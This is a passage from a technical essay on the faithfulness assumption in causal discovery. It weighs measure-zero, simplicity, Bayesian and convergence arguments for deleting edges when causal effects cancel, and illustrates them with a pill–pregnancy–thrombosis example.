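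P(x, y, z) · P(z) = P(x, z) · P(y, z)

The parameters of a discrete model are the probabilities of each variable's values given the values of its direct causes. Every term in the equation for independence is a sum of products of these parameters, so the equation sets a polynomial equal to zero. In linear Gaussian models, independence is also equivalent to a polynomial equation, in the coefficients and variances.

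If the polynomial were zero for all parameter values, the independence would always hold. When the graph does not entail the independence, one choice of parameters that makes X and Y dependent given Z is enough to rule this out. Meek constructs such a choice from a path between X and Y that Z does not block. He keeps the edges on this path and those that lead from its colliders to members of Z, gives each of these edges an association, and makes all the other variables independent.

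Masashi Okamoto's 1973 theorem then shows that the zeros of such a polynomial have measure zero. If all but one of the parameters are fixed, the polynomial generally has only finitely many roots in the remaining one. A graph with finitely many variables also has only finitely many possible independences, and a finite union of sets of measure zero has measure zero. Every graph therefore has some faithful distributions, which was not obvious for discrete variables before Meek's paper.

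*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) points out a gap in the 1995 paper's construction. Meek had assumed that if one binary variable is associated with a second, and the second with a third, then the first and third are associated either unconditionally or once the second is fixed. The lamp that glows red or green shows how this can fail when a variable has three values, but it can also fail when all the variables are binary. Meek's 1998 doctoral thesis gives a correct proof of the theorem.

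Pearl, who introduced d-separation, argues for the same condition from stability. An independence is stable if it persists when the parameters change. In a chain from pills through pregnancy to thrombosis, with no direct effect, pills and thrombosis are independent given pregnancy for any values of a and b. The independence in Hesslow's case is unstable, because raising b from 0.4 to 0.45 changes the covariance of pills and thrombosis from 0 to −0.025. Pearl compares an unstable independence to a photograph that appears to show one chair but shows two, one exactly behind the other. Moving the camera slightly would reveal the second chair.

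Researchers can check whether an independence is stable across populations. If better medical care halved the effect of pregnancy on thrombosis, the pills would become associated with thrombosis, with a covariance of 0.1. An independence that appears in many populations with different medical care and birth rates is therefore much harder to explain by cancellation than one that appears in a single survey.

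### Beyond linear and discrete models

The theorems of the 1990s assume that effects are linear with Gaussian noise or that every variable has finitely many values. Boeken and colleagues prove a result without such restrictions. The space of all possible distributions has no standard counterpart of volume, so they use total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

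For any causal graph, the faithful distributions are provably open and dense among all those that satisfy the Markov condition. Because they are dense, an arbitrarily small change can make any unfaithful distribution faithful. Because they are open, a faithful distribution stays faithful if the change is small enough.

Openness follows from a theorem that Steffen Lauritzen published in 2024. If every distribution in a sequence satisfies the same independence and the sequence converges in total variation, the limit satisfies it too. A faithful distribution therefore cannot be the limit of unfaithful ones.

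To prove density, Boeken and colleagues take an unfaithful system and mix in a small share of another system on the same graph that has the missing association. They mix each variable's mechanism separately, because pooling the two populations could create associations that the graph does not allow. The population a person came from would act as an unmeasured common cause. With separate mixing, the condition for independence is again a polynomial, now in the size of the share, so the association is present for every small enough share above zero.

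In the pill example, suppose that the direct effect of the pills is 0.3 instead of 0.2 in one per cent of women, chosen at random. The covariance of pills and thrombosis is then 0.001 instead of zero, and the causal razor no longer applies to them. The share of women with the different effect has to be small because a larger share can produce new independences. If X and Y are positively associated in one system and negatively associated in another, they can be independent in an even mixture of the two.

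Boeken and colleagues also prove a measure-zero theorem, under certain regularity conditions, for the conditional exponential families, a broad class of models that includes the linear Gaussian and discrete models. Their results extend to systems with unmeasured common causes if one requires faithfulness only to the graph of the measured variables. It is still an open question whether anything similar holds for systems with feedback, where a variable can affect itself through others.

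The general theorem, which covers unrestricted distributions, does not show that unfaithful distributions have probability zero, so it is a weaker reason for confidence than it may seem. If the faithful distributions are open and dense, the unfaithful ones are nowhere dense, but a nowhere dense set can still have positive probability. For example, one can remove ever smaller intervals from the line between 0 and 1 so that the remaining points are nowhere dense but have a total length of one half. A number drawn uniformly from the line would be one of them half the time.

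The result also depends on the measure of distance. Another common measure, weak convergence, compares only the averages of continuous functions and is more closely related to what finite samples can reveal. If Z can take a continuous range of values and the distributions are otherwise unrestricted, every distribution can be approximated arbitrarily well in this sense by distributions in which X and Y are independent given Z, so faithfulness is not stable under small changes. Boeken and colleagues recover their result for weak convergence only by restricting the distributions, for example by limiting how sharply their densities can vary.

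### From volume to probability

Parameter values at which the causal razor fails can have positive probability even where they occupy zero volume. Meek rules this out by assuming that parameters come from a smooth distribution, which he defines, in effect, as one that gives probability zero to every set of zero volume. The theorem therefore supports a claim about how often the razor fails only if real parameters follow such a distribution, which can't be established mathematically.

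It is often reasonable to assume that the coefficients come from a smooth distribution. The effect of the pill on pregnancy depends on how its hormones act on ovulation, and the effect of pregnancy on thrombosis depends on changes in the blood during pregnancy and after birth. There is no obvious reason why these two effects should combine to cancel the pill's direct effect exactly. The argument works for any smooth distribution, so two researchers can disagree about the likely size of each coefficient and still agree that exact cancellation has probability zero.

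The assumption is less plausible where a mechanism links the coefficients, as in systems tuned to cancel disturbances. Exact values can also occur without tuning. The probability that a man becomes pregnant is exactly zero, although a smooth distribution over probabilities would assign that value probability zero. Exact relations between variables can also break the causal razor. Suppose temperature affects ice cream sales and a dataset records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Given the Fahrenheit reading, the Celsius reading carries no further information about sales, and vice versa. PC will therefore delete both edges, leaving temperature unconnected to ice cream sales. The Fahrenheit equation has no noise, and the set of parameter values with exactly zero noise also has zero volume, but datasets with such variables are common. Kugler and colleagues also mention mechanistic relationships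 as a natural source of failures.

A more general difficulty is that missing arrows also have zero volume. In the space of the three coefficients, the pills have no direct effect only on the plane c = 0, which has no more volume than the surface c + ab = 0. A researcher who placed a single smooth distribution over the whole space would conclude that every arrow certainly exists and that no two variables are ever independent. To justify the causal razor, she must assign positive probability to a missing arrow but zero probability to exact cancellation.

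A small calculation shows that the choice matters. Suppose she thinks the false graph B → P ← T and the complete graph equally likely, then learns that pills and thrombosis are exactly independent. If she spread the probability of the complete graph smoothly over its coefficients, she must now be certain of the false graph. If she reserved a tenth of that probability for exact cancellation, the probability of cancellation is now 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or about 9 per cent, assuming that the other correlations favour neither graph. More data on the same three variables would not change this figure, because the two hypotheses now predict the same data.

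Defenders can give a reason for treating the two cases differently. Most pairs of variables have no mechanism that connects them directly, so we should expect many effects to be exactly zero. We should expect an effect of exactly −ab only if something keeps it at that value. This reasoning seems right for most medical surveys, but it rests on knowledge of how mechanisms arise, not on the volume of the surface. In a field where something often keeps effects in balance, the same reasoning would support giving cancellation a substantial probability.

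Papineau warns that approximate cancellation may well mislead researchers, and Meek had already suggested in 1995 that near violations were the more interesting problem. The measure-zero theorem does not rule these out, because the set of near violations has nonzero volume, as *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) notes.

### Other assumptions that exclude almost nothing

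Lin argues that even if nature's parameters do follow a smooth distribution, this would not explain why researchers should assume Faithfulness in particular, because infinitely many other assumptions also exclude only negligible sets of possibilities. His example is a deliberately contrived rival assumption in a model with three binary variables, whose parameters fill a cube. The same construction works on the surface in the pill example.

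The true coefficients (−0.5, 0.4, 0.2) in the complete graph give the same probabilities as the coefficients (−0.5, 0.3) in the graph B → P ← T. Faithfulness excludes the whole surface c + ab = 0 from the complete graph and nothing from the other. The rival assumption differs on one distribution only:

| Graph | Excluded by Faithfulness | Excluded by the rival |
|---|---|---|
| All three pairs joined | The surface c + ab = 0 | The same surface except the point (−0.5, 0.4, 0.2) |
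| B → P ← T | Nothing | The single point (−0.5, 0.3) |

A program based on the rival would keep the edge between pills and thrombosis if the correlations were exactly those of the example, and would otherwise agree with PC about that edge. If the choice is only between these two graphs, the rival is just as useful as Faithfulness. Each remaining distribution belongs to only one of the graphs, so a suitable program would find the right one as the data grew. The rival also excludes only a single point and a surface with a hole in it, both negligible. Lin and Zhang (2018), in *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem*, conclude that negligibility may justify giving up on some small set of possible systems but cannot show which set to give up on.

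Kugler and colleagues give a less artificial example. Covariance-faithfulness is the condition that two variables have zero partial correlation given a set of others exactly when the graph d-separates them. In linear Gaussian models it is equivalent to Faithfulness, so the measure-zero theorem of 1993 supports both equally. Outside those models neither implies the other. In the example, X₂ affects X₃ only by determining whether the sign of a noise term is reversed. The noise term is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so reversing it leaves the probabilities of X₃ unchanged. X₂ and X₃ are therefore independent given their common cause X₁, which violates Faithfulness. Covariance-faithfulness still holds, because all the correlations and partial correlations are nonzero. Kugler and colleagues see no principled reason to prefer Faithfulness and think the usual preference for it rests on convention.

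Defenders of the causal razor can reply that Lin's rival assumptions hardly differ from it. Each point on the surface c + ab = 0 gives the same probabilities as exactly one pair of coefficients in the graph B → P ← T, so a rival assumption that readmits the point must exclude that pair. It can do this for a point or even for a curve, such as all the cancellations in which b is exactly 0.4. But if it readmitted a patch of the surface, it would have to exclude a patch of the plane formed by the two coefficients of B → P ← T, which is not negligible. So any assumption that excludes only a negligible part of each graph's possibilities, and still allows the two to be told apart from data, must exclude nearly every case of exact cancellation in this example, as the causal razor does.

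This reply is good, but it depends on judging what is negligible separately for each graph. Within the three-dimensional space of the complete graph, all the distributions that B → P ← T can produce lie on the surface, which has no volume. A program that always drew all three edges would then be wrong only about a negligible set of distributions. Excluding that program again requires treating the graph with fewer edges as a serious hypothesis of its own, as the researcher did when she gave it half of her probability.

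One could also object that Lin's rival assumption is arbitrary, since nothing in medicine makes 0.4 a special value for the effect of pregnancy on thrombosis. Lin would agree that it is a bad assumption, but he argues that the size of the set it excludes is irrelevant to why it is bad. His own solution starts instead from how well different methods can converge to the truth. Anyone who rejects the rival because it makes an exception for one population without any reason is already relying on a view about which hypotheses are simpler or less contrived.

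## The case for the principle as a simplicity norm

Many writers defend the causal razor as a form of Occam's razor. They argue that a researcher should prefer the simpler of two graphs that fit the data equally well, which doesn't require assuming that causes never cancel. Whether this preference supports the causal razor depends on the definition of simplicity. The literature offers several, and the best-supported one gives no reason to leave out the edge in the pill example.

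### Four definitions and the pill example

A graph fits a distribution if the two satisfy the Markov condition, so that every independence the graph entails really holds. Each of the following assumptions rejects some of the graphs that fit:

- SGS-minimality, which takes its name from Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, rejects a graph if one could delete some of its arrows, leave the others as they are, and still have a graph that fits.
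- Pearl-minimality, which Judea Pearl proposed, rejects a graph if another fitting graph entails all the same independences and at least one more.
- Frugality rejects a graph if another fitting graph has fewer edges.
- Faithfulness, read as a rule of choice, rejects a graph if the distribution contains any independence that the graph does not entail.

In the linear version of Hesslow's case, pills (B) and thrombosis (T) are unconditionally independent, and no other independence holds. Seven graphs fit this distribution, namely the six complete graphs and the false graph B → P ← T, in which pregnancy (P) is a collider.

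The true graph is SGS-minimal because deleting any of its three arrows would entail an independence that does not hold. Deleting B → T would make pills and thrombosis independent given pregnancy, but their partial correlation is 0.18. Deleting B → P would make pills and pregnancy independent, but their correlation is −0.50. Deleting P → T would make pregnancy and thrombosis independent given pills, but their partial correlation is 0.35. The false graph has only two arrows, but it does not count against the true graph's minimality because, as Forster and colleagues explain, one of its arrows points the other way, so it is not a subgraph. The three stronger assumptions all reject the true graph because the false graph has one fewer edge and entails the one independence that holds, while the true graph entails none.

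| Assumption | Graphs it keeps | Keeps the true graph? |
|---|---|---|
| Markov condition alone | 7 | Yes |
| SGS-minimality | 5 | Yes |
| Pearl-minimality | 1 | No |
| Frugality | 1 | No |
| Faithfulness | 1 | No |

The order of strength in the table holds in general. Faithfulness implies frugality, frugality implies Pearl-minimality, and Pearl-minimality implies SGS-minimality. Lam gives counterexamples to each converse. *A General Framework on Conditions for Constraint-based Causal Learning* (Teh, Sadeghi and Soo, 2024) shows that if the Markov condition holds, adjacency-faithfulness, the condition behind the causal razor, also implies frugality and therefore both minimality conditions.

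Adjacency-faithfulness implies frugality. Suppose a fitting graph had fewer edges than the true one. It would lack some edge that the true graph has, and a missing edge entails that the two variables are independent given some set of the others. Since the smaller graph fits, that independence would hold in the distribution. The true graph would then join two conditionally independent variables, which adjacency-faithfulness forbids.

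### What follows from the meaning of "direct cause"

SGS-minimality has the strongest support of the four. Zhang and Spirtes (2011), in *Intervention, determinism, and the causal minimality condition*, derive it from the interventionist account of causation, which defines direct causes by the effects of changing one variable alone. The derivation also assumes the Markov condition and a strictly positive distribution, in which every combination of values has some chance of occurring.

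Roughly, if the true graph has an arrow from X to Y, then X makes a difference to Y when everything else is fixed. If every combination of values occurs, this difference also appears in non-experimental data as an association between X and Y given Y's other direct causes. A graph without the arrow would entail that X and Y are independent given those causes, so it would not fit the data.

Gebharter and Schurz, in *How Occam's Razor Provides a Neat Definition of Direct Causation*, prove that SGS-minimality requires exactly this association for every arrow. They also argue that, given the Markov condition and suitable possible interventions, SGS-minimality yields the interventionist definition of a direct cause. An interventionist therefore has little choice but to accept SGS-minimality, whatever she thinks of simplicity.

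SGS-minimality can fail when one variable completely determines another. For example, a pump might always switch on a backup pump, with water pressure depending on both. Nobody observes the two pumps in different states, so the data fit a graph with no arrow from the backup pump to the pressure. Yet an engineer who disconnected the backup pump would see the pressure fall. Zhang and Spirtes argue that interventionists still have pragmatic grounds for the condition in such cases. These grounds depend on how people will later use the graph to reason about what would happen if things were different.

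This argument gives no support to the causal razor. The pills do make a difference to thrombosis when pregnancy is fixed, so an interventionist must keep the arrow. SGS-minimality also does very little to settle the direction of causation. In their later paper on Faithfulness, Zhang and Spirtes note that it cannot rule out any causal order, because for every ordering of the variables some SGS-minimal graph fits. In the pill example, one of the five graphs it keeps makes thrombosis the cause of both pregnancy and taking the pill.

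The principle can achieve more when combined with assumptions about the form of the causal mechanisms. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) reports that SGS-minimality is enough for discovery methods that assume additive noise, where each variable is a function of its direct causes plus an independent noise term. Those methods use more than the pattern of independences, and a researcher who has only that pattern needs a stronger assumption.

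### Independences that a graph leaves unexplained

Pearl defends his version of minimality as Occam's razor, preferring simpler theories because they are "more constraining and thus more falsifiable" (quoted in Forster et al.). The complete graph is compatible with any association between pills and thrombosis. The graph B → P ← T is compatible only with no association, so almost any survey result could have refuted it, but the actual result did not.

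A closely related argument concerns explanatory power. According to Lam, if two graphs fit a distribution but only one entails all its independences, that one has more explanatory power. On the true pill graph, pills and thrombosis are independent only because the direct effect, 0.2, happens to equal the product of 0.5 and 0.4. The graph does not explain this equality. On the false graph, they are independent whatever the strengths of the arrows, so their independence does not depend on a coincidence.

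This is a good reason to prefer the false graph if the researcher knows nothing about the variables. But numerical coincidence is only one kind of implausibility. Someone who knows how pregnancy begins would sooner accept such a coincidence than the hypothesis that blood clots cause pregnancy. The argument also fails if something keeps the effects in balance, because the independence is then not a coincidence on the true graph either.

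Zhang found that Pearl-minimality and Faithfulness keep exactly the same graphs whenever some graph is faithful to the distribution, although Pearl-minimality seems more modest because it only compares graphs and never rejects them all. Zhang and Spirtes give a short proof. A fitting graph entails only independences that hold in the distribution, and a faithful graph entails all of them. The faithful graph therefore entails every independence that any other fitting graph does, and Pearl-minimality rejects every graph that entails fewer. A researcher who swaps Faithfulness for Pearl-minimality thus gains no protection in the pill example, where the false graph is faithful.

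Zhang also identified a condition under which Pearl-minimality is as safe as SGS-minimality. Lam reports that Pearl-minimality follows from SGS-minimality together with triangle-faithfulness, a part of Faithfulness that restricts only triangles (sets of three variables that are all joined to each other). If the true graph contains no triangles, triangle-faithfulness holds trivially, so the interventionist argument for SGS-minimality also supports Pearl-minimality.

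This is the best argument for a norm stronger than SGS-minimality, and it suggests that Pearl-minimality is fairly safe in systems with few edges. But the true pill graph is a triangle. A researcher who finds that pills and thrombosis are independent wants to know whether the graph has a third edge, and she cannot settle that by assuming there are no triangles.

Lam and two colleagues proved in 2022 that when no graph is faithful, Pearl-minimality also leaves at least two graphs from different Markov equivalence classes. Teh and colleagues conclude that Pearl-minimality is necessary for meaningful causal learning but too weak to take researchers beyond Faithfulness unless it is strengthened, for example with background knowledge.

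### Frugality as a ranking of graphs

Forster and colleagues argue that Faithfulness is "a simplifying assumption, rather than an assumption about simplicity". A simplicity norm should be able to rank hypotheses, but a graph is either faithful or not. Faithful graphs tend to be simple only because they have few edges, so Forster and colleagues propose counting edges directly. This norm, Frugality, ranks all the graphs that fit the data, and at least one always comes first.

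They want few edges because a graph with fewer edges is more informative. If we start with a complete graph and delete arrows one at a time, each deletion of an arrow from X to Y makes the graph entail one more independence, between X and Y given the remaining direct causes of Y. Forster and colleagues call these basic independences, and all the others that the graph entails follow from them. The five-variable thrombosis system has five of ten possible edges, so it entails five basic independences, and data could refute it by violating any one of them.

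The number of basic independences is a better measure of content than the total number of independences, since one basic independence may imply several others. This measure also allows Forster and colleagues to criticise Pearl-minimality, which keeps any graph that entails an independence no other fitting graph entails, even if that is the only independence it entails.

They illustrate this with the Nobel Prize. Suppose that high intelligence raises a person's chance of winning directly, and that it also leads people to schools that teach networking, which helps too. The true graph has four edges:

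intelligence → school → networking → prize

intelligence → prize

The prize is a collider, so if intelligence had no effect on schooling, the two would be negatively associated among laureates. If this negative association exactly offsets the positive effect of intelligence on schooling, the two are independent given the prize. The true graph does not entail this independence, but it entails two others. A graph with five edges can entail the new independence and no others. Pearl-minimality keeps both this graph and the true one, while frugality keeps only graphs equivalent to the true one.

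Frugality also does better than the causal razor in this example. The causal razor removes the two edges that the true graph lacks, but it also removes the edge between intelligence and school, because those variables are independent given the prize. No graph limited to the three remaining edges fits. The four-edge graph keeps that edge and is correct.

Frugality and the causal razor nevertheless agree in many cases. Every fitting graph must join each pair of variables that stay dependent whatever else is held fixed. If some fitting graph joins only those pairs, no fitting graph can have fewer edges, so the fitting graphs with the fewest edges are exactly those that obey the causal razor. If no fitting graph obeys the causal razor, even those with the fewest edges join two variables that are independent given some set. Preferring fewer edges therefore supports the causal razor only where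 some fitting graph obeys it.

The choice of variables can decide which of these cases applies. In an example of Lam's, the illness is a stroke, and strokes are also caused by smoking and diabetes, which are independent of each other and of pills and pregnancy. Suppose the effects of the pills on stroke cancel exactly, as they did for thrombosis. With only pills, pregnancy and stroke in the data, frugality chooses the false graph, in which stroke causes pregnancy. If the data also include diabetes, that graph implies that diabetes affects pregnancy by causing strokes, yet diabetes and pregnancy are independent. The graph can fit the data only with an extra arrow from diabetes to pregnancy that cancels this effect, and adding smoking requires another such arrow.

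| Variables in the data | Edges in the true graph | Edges in the false graph |
|---|---|---|
| Pills, pregnancy, stroke | 3 | 2 |
| The same and diabetes | 4 | 4 |
| The same, diabetes and smoking | 5 | 6 |

With all five variables, the true graph has fewer edges than any fitting graph that is not equivalent to it. Adding two causes of stroke is thus enough to make frugality select the true graph instead of the false one. The causal razor deletes the edge between pills and stroke in all three cases. Someone who accepts the razor because she prefers fewer edges should reject that deletion in the last case.

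Frugality also has risks. If the true graph in the Nobel example were the one with five edges, a researcher using frugality would choose a false graph, whereas one using Faithfulness would reject every graph and so learn that something was wrong. Forster and colleagues accept this and say that the choice between the two principles depends partly on whether a researcher worries more about accepting a false graph or missing a true one.

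A larger difficulty is that informative hypotheses are not generally more likely to be true. The complete graph can produce any distribution that B → P ← T can. Considered only as a claim about probabilities, B → P ← T is therefore a special case of the complete graph and cannot be more probable. Forster and colleagues cite Karl Popper, who valued theories for how much they rule out, but do not commit to his view. They hold that a criterion for selecting models must point to some feature other than truth, and they offer informativeness. This may be enough for a scientist choosing which hypothesis to test next, but a doctor who wants to know whether the pill causes blood clots needs a reason to think the graph is correct.

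### The Bayesian penalty for an extra parameter

Bayesian statistics offers such a reason. Suppose a researcher gives the graph B → P ← T and the complete graph equal probability before seeing any data, and spreads the probability of each smoothly over the possible values of its coefficients. She then compares the graphs by their marginal likelihoods, which are the probabilities they give the data, averaged over those values. In large samples, the logarithm of a graph's marginal likelihood is approximately its score on the Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz introduced in 1978. This score subtracts ½ ln n for each free parameter.

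The complete graph has one more parameter. If both graphs fit equally well, the complete graph's log marginal likelihood is lower by ½ ln n. The Bayes factor in favour of the simpler graph is therefore about √n, or about 32 with 1,000 cases.

The penalty arises because the complete graph allows the pills to have any overall association with thrombosis. A sample of n cases determines that association to within roughly 1/√n. If it turns out to be near zero, the simpler graph predicted this result, but only a small share of the coefficient values allowed by the complete graph did, of the order of 1/√n. The calculation therefore produces a preference for simplicity that the researcher did not put in.

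Her starting probabilities still matter. If she gave all 25 graphs on three variables the same probability, the six complete graphs together would start six times as probable as B → P ← T. After 1,000 cases, the simpler graph would be only about five times as probable as those six together. This initial disadvantage would matter less with more data, since √n keeps growing.

Suppose instead that she reserves a tenth of the complete graph's probability for exact cancellation, as in the earlier calculation. More data would not overcome this change, because under exact cancellation the complete graph predicts the independence as well as the simpler graph does.

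| Cases | Factor in favour of B → P ← T, smooth prior | Factor with a tenth reserved for cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 7.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 |

These factors are approximate because they also depend on how widely she spreads the coefficients, but the one in the last column cannot exceed 10. The Bayesian argument therefore counts strongly against a coincidental cancellation but only weakly against one that has a cause. Like the claim that exact cancellation has probability zero, it assumes that the parameters are smoothly distributed. It improves on that claim by working in finite samples and quantifying how much a given amount of data should count.

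### Counting edges or counting parameters

The Bayesian penalty depends on the number of parameters rather than the number of edges. In a linear Gaussian model the difference does not matter, since every edge has one coefficient. In a discrete model, a variable with r possible values needs r − 1 free probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes, so some edges add far more parameters than others. Lam uses the term "parameter minimality" for the rule of choosing a fitting graph with the fewest parameters. For discrete variables, parameter minimality and frugality are both weaker than Faithfulness and stronger than Pearl-minimality, but neither implies the other.

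Lam's stroke example shows how they can disagree. The true graph has an arrow from pills to pregnancy, and arrows to stroke from pills, pregnancy, smoking and diabetes. The rival graph has arrows to stroke from smoking and diabetes, and arrows to pregnancy from pills, smoking, diabetes and stroke. Suppose that doctors record stroke in three grades, such as none, mild and severe, and that the other four variables each have two values.

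| Variable | Parameters in the true graph | Parameters in the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Pills | 1 | 1 |
| Smoking | 1 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 1 |
| Pregnancy | 2 | 24 |
| Stroke | 2 × 16 = 32 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Total | 37 | 35 |

The true graph has five edges and the rival has six, so frugality selects the true graph. But the rival has fewer parameters, and with enough data the Bayesian information criterion will score it higher. If doctors recorded stroke only as present or absent, the true graph would have 21 parameters and the rival 23, and both rules would select the true graph. Recording the illness in more detail therefore reverses the ranking by parameters, even though the causes of the illness are the same.

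The reversal also affects the argument from explanation, because the two graphs leave different numbers of coincidences unexplained. On the true graph, the pills' effects must cancel separately in each of the four groups that smoking and diabetes define. With three grades of stroke, this requires two exact equalities per group, or eight in all. On the rival graph, the probability of pregnancy must be the same in all four groups, both among women who take the pill and among those who do not. This requires six equalities. With two grades of stroke, the true graph requires only four equalities, and the rival still requires six. In both cases, the graph with fewer parameters leaves fewer coincidences unexplained.

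Lam uses a similar observation against the argument from informativeness. Forster and colleagues give every basic independence the same weight, but an independence between variables with many values consists of more separate equalities than one between variables with few. Lam shows that a graph with the fewest parameters entails the most of these equalities. Anyone who wants the most testable graph therefore has reason to count parameters when the variables are discrete.

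Lam recommends choosing between parameter minimality and counting edges according to the purpose. Parameter minimality helps to avoid overfitting, where a model captures accidents of the sample, but a researcher can count edges much faster and without assuming any particular family of distributions. Lam's advice is reasonable for someone designing a program, but it is less satisfactory as a defence of the causal razor, because the two ways of counting can lead to different causal conclusions from the same data, and at most one of them is true.

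Some assumptions of discovery programs are not about simplicity in either sense. PC uses orientation-faithfulness to decide whether the middle variable of an unshielded triple is a collider, and Lam points out that this assumption has no obvious connection with simplicity. A complete graph always satisfies it, because it contains no unshielded triples, yet has as many edges as possible. The causal razor does not need orientation-faithfulness, but PC relied on that assumption when it reversed the arrow between pregnancy and thrombosis in the pill example. Defending the causal razor as a simplicity norm therefore does not by itself justify the directions that PC reports.

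### Why the simpler graph should be true

Experiments on how people judge simplicity have suggested different measures of it. Lam cites *Occam's Rattle* (2011), in which Elizabeth Bonawitz and Tania Lombrozo studied how children use simplicity and probability to draw inferences. They found evidence that people judge a causal explanation simpler when it invokes fewer causes, which Lam compares to counting edges. In 2017, Michael Pacer and Lombrozo found that people's preferences depend instead on the number of causes that an explanation leaves unexplained. In 2018, Thomas Blanchard and colleagues found that judgments of simplicity are consistent with a penalty on free parameters.

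These measures rank the two graphs in the pill example differently. The false graph has fewer edges and fewer parameters. But it leaves two variables without a cause, pills and thrombosis, while the true graph leaves only pills, so the true graph is simpler by the measure that Pacer and Lombrozo's subjects seem to use. Even if all the experiments gave the same result, they would show what people find simple, not whether simple explanations tend to be correct.

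Statisticians have good reason to avoid unnecessary parameters, because models with fewer of them usually predict new cases better. The false pill graph predicts the associations among pills, pregnancy and thrombosis in new samples from the same population as accurately as the true graph, with one fewer coefficient to estimate. It goes wrong only when someone intervenes, for example by giving the pill to women who cannot become pregnant. Predicting associations well therefore does not show that the simpler graph has the causes right.

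A forum post, *Why do minimal Bayes nets often correspond to causal models*, raises the same problem about direction. The post accepts that it is reasonable to choose the least expressive network that can produce the observed probabilities, but asks why its arrows should point from causes to effects. Pearl conjectures that in most natural phenomena, the order of events in time agrees with at least one order that a minimal graph allows. He thinks this may be because of how people choose the variables they use to describe the world.

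The conjecture is testable, and it fails in the pill example. The only Pearl-minimal graph requires thrombosis to come before pregnancy, and medical records would show many women whose thrombosis came afterwards. A researcher with those dates could reject the false graph however simple it was. Without them, she would need some other reason to expect the simpler graph to be true. The Bayesian argument provides one if she is willing to treat exact cancellation as a coincidence. Lin's alternative is to judge preferences by whether they lead to the truth as data accumulate, which does not require her to think the simpler graph more probable.

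## The case from convergence to the truth

Lin accepts that no method can find the true graph in both of two populations that have the same probabilities but different graphs, and he does not assume that either population is impossible. He asks how well any method could do across all possible populations, and proves that the methods that do best by his standards all fail in cases of exact cancellation. If those standards are right, a researcher should act as if the causal razor held in such cases, whether or not she believes it.

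### One distribution and two graphs

Lin's example has three variables, X, Y and Z, each with the values 0 and 1. The researcher knows that the true graph is one of two. The complete graph has the arrows X → Y, X → Z and Y → Z, and the collider graph is X → Y ← Z. These are the two graphs of the pill example, with X for pills, Y for pregnancy and Z for thrombosis, although the numbers are not meant to be medical. Three chances are unknown:

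- p₁ is the chance that Z = 1 when X = 1 and Y = 1
- p₂ is the chance that Z = 1 when X = 1 and Y = 0
- p₃ is the chance that Z = 1 when X = 0 and Y = 1

The researcher knows the rest of the distribution. The results in the example follow if X = 1 in half of cases, Y = 1 in a fifth of cases with X = 1 and four fifths of cases with X = 0, and Z is never 1 when X and Y are both 0.

If the complete graph is true, each unknown chance can have any value from 0 to 1, so the possibilities fill a cube. The collider graph entails that X and Z are independent, so Z = 1 must be equally likely for both values of X:

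(1/5) p₁ + (4/5) p₂ = (4/5) p₃

This simplifies to p₃ = p₁/4 + p₂, the equation of a plane. The part of the plane inside the cube contains every possibility the collider graph allows. The complete graph can also produce each of them, if the influences of X on Z along its two routes happen to cancel.

The chances (1/2, 3/4, 7/8) lie on the plane, because 1/8 + 3/4 = 7/8. They give this population:

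| X | Y | Share of cases | Chance that Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 3/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 40% | 7/8 |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0 |

Z is 1 in 70 per cent of cases whether X is 1 or 0. Either graph could have produced the table, so no number of further observations would be enough to tell them apart.

The two graphs make different predictions about a policy that forced Y to be 0 for everyone. Under the complete graph, the half of the population with X = 1 would have a 25 per cent chance of Z = 0, and the other half would be certain to have it, so the overall chance of Z = 0 would rise from 30 to 62.5 per cent. Under the collider graph, Y has no effect on Z, so the chance would stay at 30 per cent. Data on the people who already have Y = 0 cannot distinguish the graphs, because 40 per cent of them have Z = 0 under both.

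No method can be reliable in both cases. Programs that apply the causal razor fail at every point of the plane when the complete graph is true.

### Standards that a method can meet

A state is a graph together with its chances. A method converges to the truth in a state if its chance of outputting the right graph tends to 1 as the sample grows. No method can do this in every state, so Lin defines two weaker standards. A method converges almost everywhere if, for each graph, it converges in all of that graph's states except a negligible region. It converges on a maximal domain if no other method converges in all the same states and more.

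A region is negligible, or nowhere dense, if every ball in the space contains a smaller ball entirely outside the region. The plane is negligible within the cube. A point or a curve is negligible within the plane, but a patch is not.

The other standards concern how uniform convergence is. Global uniformity means that a single sample size is enough for a given reliability in all states. Adherent local uniformity is weaker. For every state where the method converges, a single sample size must be enough for that reliability in all sufficiently similar states with the same graph, so that a slight change in the chances would not undermine the method's reliability. Lin compares this to Robert Nozick's view that a person who knows something would still believe it if it were true in a slightly different way.

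Combining three standards for where with three for how gives nine modes of convergence. Any method can meet at most the following:

| Where the method converges | No uniformity required | Adherent local uniformity | Global uniformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Almost everywhere, on a maximal domain | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Almost everywhere | Possible | Possible | Impossible |

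The middle mode is the best achievable one. By Lin's theorem, when the complete graph is true, every method that achieves this mode fails to converge to the truth at every point of the plane.

### Why the best methods give up the plane

A numerical example illustrates the proof. Suppose a method achieves the middle mode but converges to the complete graph when that graph is true and the chances are (1/2, 3/4, 7/8). By adherent local uniformity, it also converges to the complete graph whenever that graph is true and the chances are close enough to these values.

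Now suppose that the collider graph is true, with the same chances. The method converges to the truth almost everywhere, so it cannot fail at every point in a patch of the plane. It must therefore converge to the collider graph at some nearby point on the plane, say (0.52, 0.745, 0.875). But the complete graph can also produce those chances. If it did, the data would have the same distribution, so the method would still converge to the collider graph. This contradicts the conclusion that the method converges to the complete graph at all nearby chances.

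The argument works however small the neighbourhood is, and it applies equally to the surface c + ab = 0 in the linear pill example. It also rules out the contrived rival to Faithfulness that makes an exception for a single point. A program based on that rival would find the complete graph at that point but not at neighbouring points of the plane, so it would lack adherent local uniformity.

The proof doesn't use the maximal domain requirement, which is there to rule out methods that fail where they don't have to. In this example, it ensures that the method finds the collider graph wherever that graph is true, and the complete graph everywhere off the plane.

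### Any number of variables

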